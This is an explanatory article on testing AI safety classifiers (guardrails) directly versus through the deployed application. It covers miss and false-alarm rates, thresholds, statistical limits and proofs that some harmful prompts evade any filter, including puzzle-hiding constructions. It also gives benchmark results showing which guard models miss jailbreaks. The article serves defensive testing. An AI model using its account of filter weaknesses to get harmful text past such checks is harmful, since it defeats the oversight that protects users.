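# Testing safety classifiers and guardrail models in isolation before testing the application they protect

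## What a guardrail is and what it means to test one alone

A guardrail is a classifier that labels text as allowed or disallowed and runs separately from the language model whose inputs or outputs it checks. It is also called a guard model or safety classifier. Companies add guardrails to chat assistants and other products built on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, because these models sometimes write hate speech, dangerous instructions or someone's private data when a user asks in the right way. The protected model, the one the guardrail checks, has usually been trained to refuse bad requests, so the guardrail adds a second check. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in their survey of these defences, *SoK*, consider it an advantage that a company can add a guardrail without changing the model's weights.

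Testers can examine a guardrail in two ways. In an application test, they send input as a user would and judge the behaviour of everything the company has deployed, including the guardrails, protected model, written instructions, retrieved documents, tools and the code that joins them. In an isolated test, they send text straight to the guardrail and read its verdict, without running the protected model. The isolated test is narrower, since it checks only whether the guardrail recognises disallowed text, but it exposes errors that the rest of the application would hide.

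### One request, from input check to reply

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's chat assistant how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. The application's code first passes the question to an input guardrail, which gives it a low danger score. The code then adds the pharmacy's instructions, and perhaps a page from a medicines leaflet, and sends everything to the protected model, which drafts an answer. An output guardrail gives the draft a low score too, so the customer sees the answer. If either guardrail had blocked the text, the customer would have received a stock refusal. Wang and colleagues formalise the check as a function that returns "allow" or "block"; on "block", a safe sentence replaces the model's response.

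Not every application has both checks, and some have more. Some guardrails run during the protected model's computation and read its internal features instead of its text. Agents, applications whose model can act through software tools, produce further material to screen. *guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime controls for agents, lists NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which adds execution checks to input and output moderation, and Presidio, which finds and redacts sensitive data in tool payloads. Reasoning models also write out their intermediate working before they answer. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats that working as another text for a guardrail to judge, since it can contain dangerous detail even when the final answer is a refusal.

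An input-only guardrail reads only the user's prompt, an output-only guardrail reads only the reply, and an exchange classifier reads both together. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used all three designs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair, one classifier for inputs and one for outputs, with the output classifier checking the reply as it streams. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier because some replies look harmless until one sees the question. The new classifier first assesses the prompt alone, then reassesses the growing reply alongside the prompt after each batch of tokens (word fragments). Hired attackers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query in the new design.

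The test data required depends on the guardrail's design. Testing an input guardrail takes only a list of prompts. Testing an output guardrail takes replies, including disallowed ones, which someone has to write or get a model to produce, and testing an exchange classifier takes prompts paired with their replies. Wu and colleagues generated replies by running 1,993 prompts through four reasoning models, two of them altered to suppress refusals. They kept 5,000 complete sets of prompt, reasoning and answer, and gave the saved texts to 18 guardrails. This still counts as an isolated test because no protected model was running when the guardrails classified the texts.

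A guardrail returns at least a label, often with a category of harm and sometimes a score. Llama Guard, an early and widely copied guardrail from Meta, is a language model fine-tuned to output a verdict of safe or unsafe. *Opir* (2026), which presents a rival classifier, notes that Llama Guard's training data follow a list of six harm categories and that its verdict depends on a policy written into its prompt. A tester who leaves out the production policy text is therefore testing something slightly different from what the company runs.

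Categories can also help to explain an error. In Amazon's Bedrock service, according to AWS's *Test your guardrail*, a tester can open a trace of the harmful categories that the guardrail detected, including those it did not block. If the trace shows the right category, a stricter setting may be enough to fix the error. Stricter settings probably won't help if the trace is empty, and the developers have to look at the training data or the policy.

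### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A miss, or false negative, is disallowed text that the guardrail lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is allowed text that it blocks. Take a guardrail that gives every prompt a score between 0 and 1 and blocks whatever scores above 0.5, and a tester who sends it 100 disallowed and 100 allowed prompts. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

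| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail lets through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 disallowed prompts | 80 correct blocks | 20 misses |
| 100 allowed prompts | 5 false alarms | 95 correct passes |

The miss rate is the share of disallowed prompts that the guardrail misses, here 20 out of 100. The false alarm rate is the share of allowed prompts that it blocks, here 5 out of 100. Because the miss rate is calculated only from disallowed prompts, adding more allowed prompts to the test doesn't change it.

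The score above which the guardrail blocks, 0.5 in the example, is the threshold. Moving it changes both errors at once, in opposite directions:

| Threshold | Misses per 100 disallowed | False alarms per 100 allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 41 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the guardrail catches twelve more bad prompts than at 0.5, but it also blocks twelve more innocent ones, such as a crime novelist's question about poisons. The classifier and its scores are the same in all three rows; only the threshold differs. Each row describes what *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) calls an "operating point", meaning the false alarm rate and the share of disallowed text caught at a fixed threshold. The paper distinguishes this from AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold and is the probability that the classifier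 scores a random disallowed text above a random allowed one. A guardrail with an excellent AUROC can still perform badly in production if its threshold is badly set.

Test tools often report a single figure as well. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, which runs a guardrail on labelled data, gives precision (the share of blocks that were correct), recall (the share of disallowed text caught) and F1, which combines the two:

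F1 = 2 × correct blocks ÷ (2 × correct blocks + false alarms + misses)

For the four-cell table, the score is 160 ÷ 185, or 86.5%. A guardrail with 5 misses and 25 false alarms on the same prompts would get 190 ÷ 220, or 86.4%. It is worth asking for the two error rates separately, because these scores are nearly equal even though the first guardrail misses four times as many harmful prompts and the second raises five times as many false alarms.

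Some products offer a few fixed threshold settings instead of an adjustable number. Google's Model Armor has three, which act on findings of low confidence and above, medium and above, or high only. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* suggests starting with the medium setting and tuning from there on your own attack and benign prompts.

Operators of live applications need very low false alarm rates because nearly everyone who uses an ordinary product is asking for something harmless. At a false alarm rate of 5%, an application with a million harmless requests a day would turn away 50,000 of them. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. The earlier pair of classifiers had refused 0.38% of production traffic, which the researchers thought limited the pair's usefulness. Their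 final system refused 0.05%. These production figures include correct flags, so the share of traffic wrongly flagged is lower. The right threshold also depends on what the application does with a flag. In one version of their system, a first classifier that used little compute had a much looser threshold and flagged about 10% of traffic. This was tolerable because flagged exchanges went to a stronger classifier instead of being refused.

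Measuring rates this low requires large samples. A guardrail that wrongly blocks 3% of allowed prompts would get through a test of 100 such prompts with no false alarms about one time in twenty. XSTest, a common set for measuring false alarms, has 250 safe prompts, so one wrong block registers as 0.4%, four times the rate Anthropic's researchers were calibrating to.

### The isolated test and the application test

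| | Isolated test | Application test |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | The guardrail's own endpoint, or a local copy of it | The chat window or interface that users have |
| What the tester observes | Label, category or score for each text | The reply, and any action the application takes |
| What counts as failure | A miss or a false alarm | A harmful result, or a harmless request that the application refuses |
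| Access needed | Credentials for the guardrail or its weights, plus the production threshold and policy | A user account, plus logs to find out which part stopped an attempt |

The main figure from an application test is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in the harmful result. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows the text and the protected model still produces harmful content. With a single guardrail, the attack success rate therefore cannot exceed the miss rate on the same attempts, and it may be far lower. If the protected model refuses 15 of the 20 missed prompts in the example, the miss rate is 20% but the attack success rate is 5%. Wu and colleagues found that, in practice too, unsafe prompts do not necessarily lead to unsafe answers.

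Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing language-model applications, supports both kinds of test, and its guide *Testing and Validating Guardrails* covers both. To test an application, the tester gives Promptfoo the web address of the application with its guardrails switched on, and writes a short adaptor that extracts the reply and any sign that a filter fired, such as a field in the response header. To test a guardrail in isolation, a short script sends each prompt directly to the guardrail service. The guide includes scripts for Microsoft's Azure content filter and for the ApplyGuardrail call in Amazon's Bedrock. It also recommends measuring false alarms as well as correct detections.

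The Azure script collects a severity score for each of hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and flags the text if any score exceeds 0.5. The tester's script sets that threshold, with a comment to adjust it as needed. If the application uses a different threshold, the test doesn't measure the miss rate of the guardrail as deployed.

An application test can return a clean result even though the guardrail never ran. Promptfoo's *Guardrails* states that a pass does not prove that a guardrail ran, because the tool treats a response without any guardrail data as unflagged. Promptfoo also reports, citing Google's documentation, that Vertex AI can skip Model Armor and carry on when the service is unreachable. A direct call to Model Armor returns an execution status along with the findings, so the tester can set aside partial or failed runs as undecided.

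However, calling a guardrail directly cannot show whether the application acts on the verdict. Many guardrails run in a detect-only mode, which records a finding but still lets the unsafe text reach the user. An isolated test would count this as a correct block. Only testing through the application or checking its configuration would reveal the failure.

### Where OWASP places guardrail tests, and what they require

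The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, published in January 2025 by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security nonprofit, divides red teaming, or testing by simulated attack, into four phases. The model phase tests the language model by itself for bias, toxicity and weak refusals. The implementation phase covers guardrails, the data that the application retrieves, and controls such as model firewalls. The system phase then covers the rest of the deployed software and its supply chain, and the runtime phase covers what happens when people and other AI components interact with the product.

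Guardrail tests thus belong to the second phase, though the boundaries between phases are loose. OWASP also uses "guardrail" for instructions in the protected model's prompt, which are not a classifier and have no separate endpoint for a tester to query. Content moderation appears again in the third phase's checklist, among the input controls.

OWASP notes that some security tests do not need the model at all. For content moderation filters, it suggests that hand-written test cases may be more efficient than trying to elicit malicious responses from the model. This is probably because an output guardrail receives a disallowed reply only when the protected model writes one, and a well-trained model seldom does. A tester can run fifty hand-written bad replies through the guardrail within minutes. Coaxing the same replies out of the model might take days, and the sample would be limited to whatever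 the model happened to produce. OWASP offers the suggestion as practical advice, not as a finding about how much time the method saves.

OWASP's *AI security testing*, a page from a sister project, tells testers to send attacks through the system's interface rather than directly to the model, so that the filters used in production take part. This is a warning against testing the model without its filters, and it doesn't rule out testing a filter alone. The same page also recommends component tests, such as sending crafted tool calls straight to the layer that validates them, or querying a document index directly to check whether it enforces users' permissions.

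Both kinds of test need the owner's consent. OWASP asks testers to follow the usual standards for authorisation, logging and data disposal, and to settle permissions and data handling before they start. An isolated test often involves two owners, the company that runs the application and the vendor that hosts the guardrail, and the company cannot give permission on the vendor's behalf.

Test results need careful handling because the texts a guardrail missed will keep getting past it until someone fixes it, and a commercial guardrail may protect many applications besides the one under test. It makes sense to share the texts only with the people who will fix the guardrail, to tell the vendor, and to give everyone else only the type of miss and its rate. For an output guardrail, these precautions have to begin before the first test because the disallowed half of the test set consists of harmful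 replies.

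## Why a direct test reveals misses that the application hides

A disallowed prompt does harm only if it gets through every check in the application. In an application with an input guardrail, a protected model and an output guardrail, the chance of harm is three chances multiplied together:

chance of harm = chance that the input guardrail misses the prompt × chance that the model complies, given that miss × chance that the output guardrail misses the reply, given both

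An application test measures only the combined result of the three parts. When the tester gets a refusal, any of the three may have produced it, and the tester can't tell which from the wording if the company uses the same text for every refusal.

### How refusals mask misses

Suppose a tester has 1,000 disallowed prompts and the application has no output guardrail, so the third chance is 1. The input guardrail misses 200 of the prompts. The protected model refuses 180 of those and answers 20. The attack success rate in the application test is therefore 2%, while the guardrail's miss rate in an isolated test is 20%. Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only the 2% might think the guardrail was catching 98% of disallowed prompts.

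Now the company switches to a model that refuses only half of the prompts the guardrail misses. 100 prompts succeed, and the attack success rate is 10%. A team that had run only application tests would see that rate rise fivefold and would probably blame the new model. The guardrail missed just as many prompts before the switch, but the old model refused most of them.

The same attack success rate can also come from very different guardrails:

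| Guardrail's miss rate | Model complies after a miss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 4% | 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% |

In the last row, the guardrail blocks nothing, perhaps because someone left it in detect-only mode, and the application test still gives 2%.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, measured a real chain of this kind stage by stage. They sent 1,097 attack prompts from a public benchmark to an input guardrail, passed the ones it missed to a language model, and sent the model's replies back to the same guardrail. Llama Guard missed 34.37% of the prompts, and ShieldGemma, a smaller guardrail from Google, missed 79.49%. These figures were identical for all three language models because the guardrail read each prompt before any model ran. The share of replies that then passed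 the output check did depend on the model, ranging from 58.89% to 67.37% with Llama Guard. Other developers had tuned these models to answer harmful questions, so refusals would have hidden few of the guardrail's misses, whereas an ordinary protected model would have hidden more.

The second chance in the formula is the model's compliance rate on prompts that the guardrail missed. A refusal rate from a published benchmark can't replace it, because a prompt that disguises its purpose well enough to pass a classifier may also be more likely to get the model to comply. Two guardrails in a row can have related errors too. If each misses 20% of attempts and their errors are unrelated, 4% get past both, but if they miss the same kinds of attempts, the figure could be close to 20%. These later chances can only be measured by an experiment that runs the parts together.

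Masking also means that a tester needs more prompts to collect the same number of misses. At a miss rate of 20%, a tester who wants 20 misses to study needs about 100 prompts when testing the guardrail directly. Testing through the application in the first row of the table takes about 1,000, assuming the tester sees only the prompts that succeed. Logs of each guardrail verdict would remove this disadvantage, but outside testers seldom have them.

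The problem is worse for an output guardrail. In the example, 1,000 prompts produce only 20 disallowed replies. If the company adds an output guardrail and it misses 5 of them, the measured miss rate is 25%, but with only 20 replies the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. The company can avoid this shortage by testing the guardrail directly on a file of saved replies that contains more disallowed ones.

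### Misses that the model would have refused

The attack success rate is the better figure for deciding whether to release this application this week, since the model refused 180 of the 200 misses and they did no harm. The argument for worrying only about the other 20 is less convincing over a longer period.

A refusal on one attempt doesn't guarantee a refusal on the next. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports repeated tests of two models on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. A Qwen model gave no unsafe reply to 4,923 of the prompts in five attempts each. In a separate run of 150 attempts each, 790 of those apparently safe prompts, or 16.0%, produced at least one unsafe reply. For a Gemma model, the figure was 214 out of 5,610, or 3.8%. The overall share of unsafe replies hardly changed between runs (7.50% and then 7.54% for Qwen), so the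 average did not show how many more prompts could fail.

Those numbers also partly support the objection, since 84% of the apparently safe prompts stayed safe in all 150 attempts with Qwen and 96% did with Gemma. But a guardrail normally classifies the same text the same way every time, so a user whose prompt gets past it can keep resending that prompt to the model.

Companies also replace protected models, sometimes several times a year, and may keep the same guardrail. One guardrail can serve several applications, including some whose models refuse much less. A miss that is harmless because one model refuses the request can therefore cause harm when the guardrail protects a different model.

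A guardrail prevents harm only on prompts that the model would otherwise answer. If it blocked exactly the prompts that the model refuses anyway, it could have a low miss rate and still prevent no harm. The isolated test has a real weakness here because it counts every miss equally. Testers still need it to find the misses, but they can then replay each one to the protected model several times and prioritize fixing those that the model answers.

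### Scores, cost and causes

An application gives its user an answer or a refusal, while many guardrails also return a score. With a threshold of 0.5, disallowed prompts that score 0.51 and 0.99 are both correctly blocked, but a small change of wording might make the guardrail miss the first one. A tester who saves the scores can also calculate the miss rate at any other threshold without sending the prompts again.

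Direct tests take less time and compute than application tests. Testing an input guardrail directly takes one call per prompt to a fairly small model, while an application test also runs the protected model until it has written a whole reply. Ball and colleagues point out that most guardrails have far fewer parameters than the models they protect (Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion), partly because a very large guardrail would add delay and expense.

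A judge then has to decide whether the reply is harmful. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score each reply from 1 to 5, and counted only a 5 as a successful attack. The measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a 96.0% success rate for one class of attack when replies were judged by keyword matching and 2.7% when they were judged by a language model. An isolated test of an input guardrail needs no judge of replies and produces no harmful text. It does need correctly labeled prompts, because a wrong label can make a correct decision count as a miss or a false alarm.

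Isolated tests are also easier to repeat. A classifier whose weights haven't changed gives the same text nearly the same score each time, so if the results change after an update, the update is the likely cause. Protected models are less consistent. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 sampled replies per configuration. Failures persisted even though the prompts and settings stayed fixed, and about 5.5% of replies failed with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Guardrails that are themselves language models can vary in the same way if the operator lets them sample their verdicts. A vendor may also update a hosted guardrail between two runs, so testers should record the version and settings each time.

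Finally, when a direct test finds a miss, there is little doubt about what needs fixing. When an attack succeeds through the application, developers might retrain the protected model, rewrite its instructions or add an output check. Any of these could make the test pass while the input guardrail still misses the same prompt. In a direct test, only the guardrail can be at fault, and developers can rerun the prompt to see whether a change to the guardrail worked.

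### What a test without misses proves

Suppose a guardrail blocks all 300 disallowed prompts in a test. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the miss rate is p and the prompts are independent random draws, the chance of seeing no misses in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. For 300 prompts, the limit is 1%.

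Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications, for samples of more than 30. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many prompts, so 3,000 prompts blocked without a miss give a limit of 0.1%. The same calculation applies to false alarms when every harmless prompt is allowed.

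Even a low limit on the miss rate can allow many misses in a busy application. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure probability by the number of queries. By this method, if an application receives 50,000 disallowed prompts a month and its guardrail misses 1% of them, 500 a month reach the protected model.

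How much a result of zero failures means depends on how well the test could have detected one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, makes this one of its two main questions about studies that report no harm. An application test is poor at detecting guardrail misses because most of them don't affect its results. If 300 disallowed prompts produce no harmful result, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the attack success rate. That result is compatible with a guardrail miss rate of 10% if the model refuses 90% of what the guardrail misses, and with a guardrail that blocks nothing if the model refuses 99%.

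The rule covers only the kind of prompt that the tester sampled, because its derivation assumes random draws from one population. If a guardrail misses none of 300 English questions about weapons, the result puts an upper bound on its miss rate for English questions about weapons in roughly the same style, but not for prompts in Swahili, long documents, or prompts that someone rewrites after seeing what the guardrail blocks.

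A test set that mixes many kinds of prompt gives only a loose limit on the miss rate for each kind. If a guardrail blocks all 300 prompts in a set spread evenly over ten languages, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1% for the whole set but about 10% for each language, which has only 30 prompts. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which concerns drug safety, likewise applies the rule separately to age and gender groups. Separate limits matter more for guardrails than for drugs because attackers choose which prompts to send. A 1% miss rate might come from one rare class of prompt that the guardrail misses every time, and an attacker who discovers that class can then send only prompts of that class.

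The prompts also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests are closer to ten tests than to 300. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines AI developers' published evaluations with zero or near-zero results and finds that they count different things. In one result, OpenAI counted repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither count can go directly into a formula that assumes independent trials, and a reported 0% with no denominator puts no limit on the true failure rate. A guardrail test report should therefore state the number of distinct prompts, how the tester chose them, and what counted as a miss.

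### Proofs that some prompt will get through

Testing more prompts brings the limit closer to zero but never to zero. Some theorists argue that no guardrail could have a true miss rate of zero. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*), Vassilev (2026), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will evade it. He uses "guardrails" broadly, to include written policies, the cleaning of training data and monitoring as well as classifiers.

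Vassilev's argument adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, according to which no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. The proof, in his December 2025 preprint, follows a later version of the theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. There are infinitely many disallowed prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. For any large number n, only finitely many computer programs are n bits or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many disallowed prompts, it is true that no program that short outputs them.

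Suppose a checker could verify this fact about some prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches all pairs of prompts and proofs until the checker accepts one, then prints that prompt. The program needs only about log₂ n bits to store the number n, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. Yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the fact, even though it is true.

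The proof shows that a checker cannot verify certain statements about the length of programs. Vassilev then concludes in a single sentence that some prompts evade any policy, and that step needs more support. A guardrail can block a prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that prints it. A guardrail that blocks everything would be useless, but it would have no misses, and the theorem has no condition on false alarms that would rule it out.

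Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is finite, so a complete list of correct labels could exist in principle, but he notes that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt. His conclusion is very plausible, given how many ways there are to phrase a request, but the proof establishes less than NIST claimed in its June 2026 announcement.

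Ball and colleagues rule out a guardrail that blocks everything by requiring that the guardrail accept innocent prompts with high probability. They also assume that it runs much faster than the protected model and cannot read the model's weights while in use. Finally, they assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that are quick to set but take a long, fixed amount of step-by-step computation to solve, however many computers work on them.

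Under these assumptions, they prove that for some protected model, harmful prompts can be written so that no guardrail of this kind can tell them from innocent ones. Roughly, each prompt conceals a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the guardrail does not. A companion theorem covers output guardrails, including ones that run longer than the model, but it assumes that the harm in a reply becomes apparent only after still more computation, by the user or in the outside world.

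The proof's obvious weakness is that the researchers designed the model for it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede in their earlier preprint, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, that the model "may exhibit contrived behavior". They reply that flaws which looked artificial in theory have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. In the 2026 version, they add that a filter imposed from outside should work for every model, so one bad model is enough to show that it doesn't.

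That argument is strong against a vendor who promises that a guardrail will protect any model, but weaker against a company protecting one known model, because the theorem doesn't show that this model is one of the bad ones. The researchers' small experiments suggest that the gap in computing power matters in real systems too. The theorem doesn't cover guardrails that read the protected model's internal features, or input guardrails with as much computing power as the model.

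Neither proof shows how hard it is to find such a prompt in a real application. Vassilev points out that his proof gives attackers no method for finding one. Ball and colleagues show that the harmful prompts are easy to write, but only for the model they constructed. A proof that such prompts exist does not establish whether they are common or so rare that nobody ever finds one.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads computer programs before letting them run. It proves that no rulebook with mechanically checkable evidence can clear every safe program without also clearing an unsafe one. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to defeat the gatekeeper, and found this obstruction "adversarial rather than typical". He states that the theorems give no probability of harm. The same caution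 applies to guardrails, although the comparison is only an analogy because programs are not prompts.

Vassilev's conclusion is consistent with a guardrail that misses one disallowed prompt in five and with one that misses one in ten million. Someone sending disallowed prompts at random would need about five attempts, on average, to get past the weaker one and ten million to get past the stronger one. Real attackers learn from each attempt, so they may need far fewer. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new adversarial prompts, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. A company can't use a proof to determine how close its guardrail is to that point, but counting the attempts its testers need for each new miss gives at least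 a rough idea.

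## What fixed test sets show about guardrails

Most published measurements of guardrails come from fixed test sets. A tester gathers prompts in advance, labels each one as disallowed or allowed, sends each to the guardrail once and compares the verdict with the label. The prompts stay the same regardless of what the guardrail blocks, so a tester can use the same set to compare many guardrails, or one guardrail before and after an update.

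### Comparing guardrails at the same false alarm rate

The test gives a miss rate and a false alarm rate, but many reports lead with accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the labels. Accuracy depends on what share of the prompts are harmful. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails that anyone can download, on a set in which 65% of the prompts were harmful. Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts and allowed 91.2% of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 85.3%. A community version of Llama Guard caught 4.5% and allowed 99.4%, for an accuracy of 38.0%. If only 7% of the prompts had been harmful, the same error rates would have given the Llama Guard version a higher accuracy than Qwen3Guard, 92.8% against 90.6%, even though it missed 95.5% of the harmful prompts.

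F1 has a similar problem because it depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test set. A guardrail that catches 90% of harmful prompts and blocks 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 92% on a set where 200 of 450 prompts are harmful, but only 70% on a set where 7% are harmful.

A fairer comparison sets each guardrail's threshold so that all of them block the same share of allowed prompts, say 1%, and then compares misses. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) shows how misleading a detection rate can be without this step. Among the 33 systems it compared, the commercial product Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to break its rules, but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the same style. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose OpenAI model that the researchers prompted to act as a guardrail, caught 90.5% of jailbreaks and flagged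 15.9% of the harmless requests. Lakera Guard missed fewer jailbreaks, but few companies could use it at that setting.

Matching false alarm rates requires scores, but some hosted products, such as Amazon's Bedrock guardrail, return only a verdict. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDSET-X*, give this as a reason for not comparing guardrails by score. They also doubt that the probabilities extracted from models like Llama Guard are calibrated. In a calibrated model, 80% of the texts scored 0.8, for example, are harmful. But matching false alarm rates doesn't require calibration. The tester only has to find the score threshold at which each guardrail blocks 1% of the allowed prompts. For a product without scores, the best substitute is to report both error rates at every setting it offers.

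### Young's test of ten guardrails

Young's set had 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these, 1,300 came from public sources, including the research benchmark JailbreakBench, two collections of jailbreaks, and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new. Young's counts for each source add up to 1,545, so one of them must be wrong, but the totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts fit the published accuracies. Each guardrail received each prompt once, and a program sorted each reply into "refuse" or "allow".

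| Guardrail | Accuracy (95% interval) | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3% (83.4–87.1) | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8% (80.8–84.8) | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0% (78.9–83.0) | 77.1% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4% (59.9–64.8) | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.7% (58.2–63.3) | 44.8% | 89.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% (57.4–62.5) | 57.6% | 64.1% |
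| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5% (52.9–58.0) | 49.9% | 65.7% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7% (52.2–57.2) | 32.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% (45.9–51.0) | 21.8% | 97.3% |
| Llama Guard 7B (community) | 38.0% (35.5–40.5) | 4.5% | 99.4% |

To calculate the intervals, Young redrew 1,445 verdicts at random from the originals 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and took the middle 95% of the resulting accuracies. The intervals for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard overlap, but both guardrails read the same prompts, which allows a more sensitive comparison. McNemar's test ignores every prompt that both guardrails got right or both got wrong. If one guardrail alone is right on b prompts and the other alone on c, the test statistic is

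χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

With b = 60 and c = 20, for example, the statistic is 20, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 100,000 tests. Qwen3Guard's lead over each of the other nine was significant at p < 0.001. Young had set the cut-off at 0.0011 instead of the usual 0.05 because ten guardrails make 45 pairs, and some would differ by luck.

Two of the three Llama Guard models detected only 4.5–21.8% of harmful prompts, though Young gives that range for Llama Guard models in general. The third, Llama Guard 3 1B, caught 57.6% but failed to allow 35.9% of the harmless prompts.

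NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% of its replies, and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. When a prompt asked for a fake news article for a journalism class, the Granite model wrote one. According to Young, this happens because developers build such guardrails from chat models, and some prompts bring back the chat behaviour. Young found these replies with an automatic search for long, conversational output and checked a sample by hand.

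Young considers this worse than an ordinary miss because the guardrail itself produces harmful text. In most applications, users never see that text because code searches it for a label, so the effect depends on whether the code blocks or allows a prompt when it finds no label. Unreadable verdicts may have been common. According to Young's error analysis, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B let through 12.5% of harmful prompts, but it caught only 49.9%. In the remaining 37.6%, the program probably found neither verdict in the reply, and a test report should count these cases separately.

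The failure may also depend on how the tester prompts the guardrail. Wang and colleagues sent 203 prompt injections, texts that try to give a model new instructions, to guardrails built on language models, and none of the guardrails stopped classifying. In Young's own experiment with seven prompt templates, ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by no more than one percentage point.

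### Whether contamination explains the drop on new prompts

Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests the cause may be contamination, where the guardrail's training data includes test prompts or close copies of them. A high score on the public prompts would then partly reflect memorization.

Before looking for a cause, one has to correct for the mix of prompts. Harmless prompts make up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guardrail that allows nearly everything loses accuracy on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. Young doesn't give that share for each set, but it has to lie within a narrow range, depending on how many of the ten new harmless prompts the guardrail got right:

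| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

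Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point drop in accuracy came almost entirely from the change in the proportion of harmful to harmless prompts. The three most accurate guardrails did get worse at catching harmful prompts, by far more than the 8.2-point margin of error Young gives for the new set.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points of accuracy, and Young suggests that it may therefore be a better choice where a company expects new attacks. A small drop alone is weak evidence for choosing a model, since random guessing would show no drop. The Granite model caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard, but it failed to allow 34% of harmless prompts, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard.

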